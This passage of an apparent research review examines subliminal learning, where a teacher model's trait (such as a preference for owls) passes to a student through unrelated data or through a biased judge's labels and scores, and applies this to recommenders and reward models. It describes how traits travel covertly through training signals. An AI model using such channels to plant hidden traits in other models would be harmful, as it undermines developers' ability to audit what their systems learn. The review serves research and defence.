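In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for cases where the teacher's trait comes from a prompt. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the model's activations in a fairly constant direction, and that the student learns to shift its own activations in a similar direction. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the preference. This may be why adapters help, since even a very small one can add a single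 direction. Similarly, Nief and colleagues found that the strongest direction in their adapters alone reproduced most of the effect at ranks below 64.

Schrodi and colleagues looked at which parts of the data carry the preference. A cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would write the same thing at most positions in a sequence, but different digits at a few, which they call divergence tokens. Nief and colleagues report that excluding these positions from training stops the preference from passing to the student. Ties between certain numbers and animals inside the model, an earlier explanation, can't fully account for the effect. Under that explanation, making "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely, but Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences still passed on without the tied numbers.

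These accounts are compatible, because one describes where the signal is in the data and the other describes what changes in the student. Both also fit the fact that the teacher and student need the same starting weights, if the link between an animal and particular digits is an accident of one model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link is accidental by adding random noise to a model's weights before making the teacher and student from it. The noise should have weakened the effect if the link depended on meaning, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

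### What this implies for recommenders

None of these experiments involved a recommender, so applying them to one is inference. An online shop's content model shares no weights with the table of item vectors it learns from. The table also doesn't take photographs or descriptions as inputs, so it has no decision boundary over them for the student to reconstruct. It contains only the vectors, and the training target already includes the vector for every product the student trains on. Hidden transfer is therefore unlikely.

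The vectors can still contain unexpected patterns, such as the importance of release dates that Barkan and colleagues found in film data. But these patterns are in the target, so researchers can test for them, for example by trying to predict a film's release year from its vector. This makes behavioural embeddings easier to audit than the number sequences, at least for biases that someone thinks to check.

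The case is less clear if the teacher also uses content, as FREEDOM does in Meehan and Pauwels's experiments. A student with the same inputs might learn how FREEDOM would treat descriptions unlike any in the training data, much as Ojha and colleagues' students learned how their teacher treats unfamiliar colours.

Some of the vision students in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study started from the same SigLIP weights as their teacher. But training on human choices changed only the added transformation, not SigLIP's weights. The theorem's mechanism depends on a change in weights that the teacher and student share, so it would have passed on little.

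### Reward models and policies with the same base

A reward model and a policy come closer to the theorem's conditions if developers build both from the same language model, but developers don't always do this. For example, P[Love] and the chatbot that Meta trained with it started from Llama models of different sizes.

Even with a shared base, the theorem doesn't apply directly. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, not to copy its outputs. The distillation method of Fisch and colleagues is closer because it fits the policy's probabilities to differences in the reward model's scores, but those scores come from a separate layer.

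A single score per answer may also convey little about the teacher. In Li and colleagues' digit experiment, accuracy rose sharply as the number of spare outputs went from one to ten. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen students to match only some of the 3,584 numbers in the cat-loving teacher's internal vector. Matching one number left the preference for cats at about 6%, but matching between two and five raised it to 50–63%. However, a reward model scores many answers, so small effects could add up.

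There is some direct evidence that judgements can carry a hidden trait. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased language model acting as a judge can pass traits to a neutral student just by choosing the better of two answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits also travel through a judge's scores. In both cases the judge is a language model with a trait, so these results don't show that human raters' biases can pass on in this way. Human raters share no weights with any model, so a bias of theirs would first have to reach the reward model through their visible choices before it could pass unseen to the policy.

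A fairly simple experiment could measure this second step. Researchers could train two reward models on the same choices, one built from the policy's base model and one from a different base, and give both a harmless trait such as a preference for owls. They would then train a separate copy of the policy with each, using only questions and answers unrelated to animals, and repeat the procedure with reward models that lack the trait. If the policy came to prefer owls only when the reward model with that preference shared its base, developers would have a reason to build the policy and reward model from different bases, even though the other base would introduce its own values.
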